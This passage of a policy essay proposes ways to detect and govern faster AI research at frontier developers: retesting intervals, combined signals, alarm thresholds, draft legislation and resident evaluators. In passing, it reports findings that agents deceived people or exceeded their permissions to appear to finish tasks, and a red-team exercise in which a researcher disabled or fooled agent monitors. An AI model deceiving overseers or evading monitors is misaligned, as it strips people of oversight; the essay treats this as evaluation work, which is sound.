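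The three leading developers once tied their tests to progress directly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for them when effective compute had more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a three-month rule to catch improvements made after the main training. All three companies have since revised these documents, but the original triggers show how such a rule responds to a change of pace. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as its example of a baseline, and 81-fold as the doubled rate:

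| Retest after effective compute grows | Interval at ninefold a year | Interval at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 33 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 42 weeks | 21 weeks |

These intervals shorten even if nobody notices the acceleration, as long as the company keeps measuring effective compute. Measuring it is difficult because estimates of algorithmic efficiency are very uncertain. A fixed maximum interval, such as three months, would limit the damage from a bad estimate.

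Olejarz and colleagues' square-root rule for how often to test the environment is less strict. Under it, if the pace is 1.9 times as fast, assessments should take place every 4.4 months instead of every six. But that rule only minimises total cost, and a developer that has promised to act before a particular level of capability needs the stricter interval.

### Combining signals that fail differently

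Each measure of AI research capability has a known flaw, so it makes sense to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they share the same flaw. Suppose that each of n signals estimates the pace of progress with an error of standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The average of the signals then has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four equally noisy signals halves the error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging four signals cuts the error by only about a fifth, and no number of signals can cut it by more than 30%. Adding another coding benchmark to existing ones may therefore help less than adding a cruder measure of something other than coding.

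The signals from Anthropic can be put on a common scale with Redwood Research's formula for labour and compute, assuming that algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress:

| Signal in 2026 | Reading | Overall pace it implies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, October | 1.9 times the old slope | 1.9 | Few difficult tasks left, nearly all well specified |
| Code output, April to June | 2.5-fold uplift (Kwa) | 1.4 | Counts only help with coding |
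| Staff polls, October | 12-fold uplift | 2.9 | People misjudge their own speed |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, and the readings come from different months. The staff polls deserve the least weight because, according to Brinsa, they were informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. Even so, three measures with different weaknesses all suggest that research sped up, which is better evidence that it did than of how much.

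Finding the cause requires other signals. METR's interviews helped because two of the eleven researchers it quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor, as dprkay notes. The most useful addition would be a record of how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments and safety work. This would help settle whether extra experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, and would also cover the check that Anthropic dropped.

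In its four-company pilot, METR combined six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information about how each company used its agents, and reports of real incidents. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. Evaluators therefore need to inspect apparent successes by hand, or scores may rise partly because agents have become better at cheating.

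### A cheap alarm, then a study

An assessment like METR's is too slow to run after every new model, but a developer can update an index within days. The developer can therefore use the index as a first alarm, then run the assessment to check whether the alarm is correct. On Anthropic's scores, a detector set to allow one false alarm per twenty models would have raised an alarm between about February and April 2026.

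With a new model every two months, one false alarm per twenty models means one every forty months. Each would lead to a needless study of about half a person-year, which is very little work in exchange for detection two months earlier than with a stricter setting. Loosening the detector further, to one false alarm per six models, would not speed up detection on average, because the same model would still trigger the alarm.

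A study that took as long as METR's but started right after the alarm could have produced results between about May and July instead of in November. Even if the jump at Mythos Preview had left the result unclear, it would have been useful in May, since officials could have asked for another assessment after the next two models.

The alarm saves time only if everyone knows what happens next, and the slow parts of the response have to start at the first alarm. Anthropic's plans for the research threshold include "moonshot" projects to achieve new levels of security. If such a project takes a year, starting it only after confirmation would require a margin of at least 29 points, more than three times the margin for sixteen weeks. Developers can also take easier steps on weak evidence, such as preserving copies of models and telling a regulator that a study has begun.

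Developers have so far made most of the decisions about the response themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

A law could set the response in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

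That deadline covers only notification. After an eleven-week study, it would limit only the last three days of an 80-day delay. The listed risks are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control, so research acceleration isn't covered. The government could block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A finding that research had doubled in speed would not by itself let officials act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic says the proposals are sensible and that it has advocated them since June.

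### Standing access for outsiders

Outside evaluators lose time whenever they have to negotiate access. If METR had already been inside Anthropic at the cut-off date of the August report, it could have started 28 days sooner and worked alongside Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic gave METR more than it had expected, including time with researchers who could explain the internal numbers, but Anthropic could decline any request. METR took no payment, though Bot Mutiny reports that it used Anthropic's models for free in the work, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Permanent evaluators would face such conflicts more often, because they would spend years among people who might hire them.

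Access can also reveal faults that documents don't. In the spring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted in place of a model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's notes as well would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR and Redwood Research later found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise there. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems.

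These arrangements all depend on the company's consent, but a proposed American law would change that. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials could use that power to respond directly to a finding that research had sped up.

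The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At its present pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it once made in nearly three years. Congress could act sooner by issuing a subpoena. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. This would give lawmakers the redacted evidence once, whereas resident evaluators would see each new model as it arrived.

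### What could go wrong

Regular assessments would be affordable, since repeating METR's work every three months at four companies would take about nine people working full-time. Finding people who can do the work would be harder, because METR already lacks the staff to test every new release.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But if the details would help rivals, as Anthropic says, publishing all the evidence would speed up the progress the assessment is meant to track. Government evaluators could still examine the evidence under secrecy rules and publish their conclusions, the length of each stage and a description of anything withheld. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so the number of evaluators should stay small.

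False alarms become a problem when there are many detectors. If four companies were each monitored with five separate signals, and each signal gave one false alarm every forty months, officials would receive one every two months and would soon stop taking them seriously. Combining each company's signals into one score, with a single threshold, would cut the rate to one every ten months.

The remaining objection is that caution could slow safety research. Anthropic warns in its policy that a careful developer that paused alone could fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against some responses, especially a pause by a single company, but a weak one against measurement, because logging work and testing internal models take some staff time and computing power but don't require a pause.

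### If growth is not exponential

Most of these practices would be worthwhile even if capability rose by the same amount every year. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, outsiders can catch errors that staff miss, and two signals with different flaws are better than one. A two-stage alarm makes sense whenever a study is much less burdensome than a mistaken response.

The margin and the interval between assessments depend more on the growth law. At a steady 29 points a year, a developer can calculate both once and keep them. If the pace doubles every seven months, the margin for a sixteen-week lag is about 19 points now and will be about 60 a year from now. A threshold that leaves enough time today would leave less than six weeks by then. Recalculating the margin after each new model takes an analyst a few minutes, and using the upper estimate of the pace gives some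 protection until the next model arrives.
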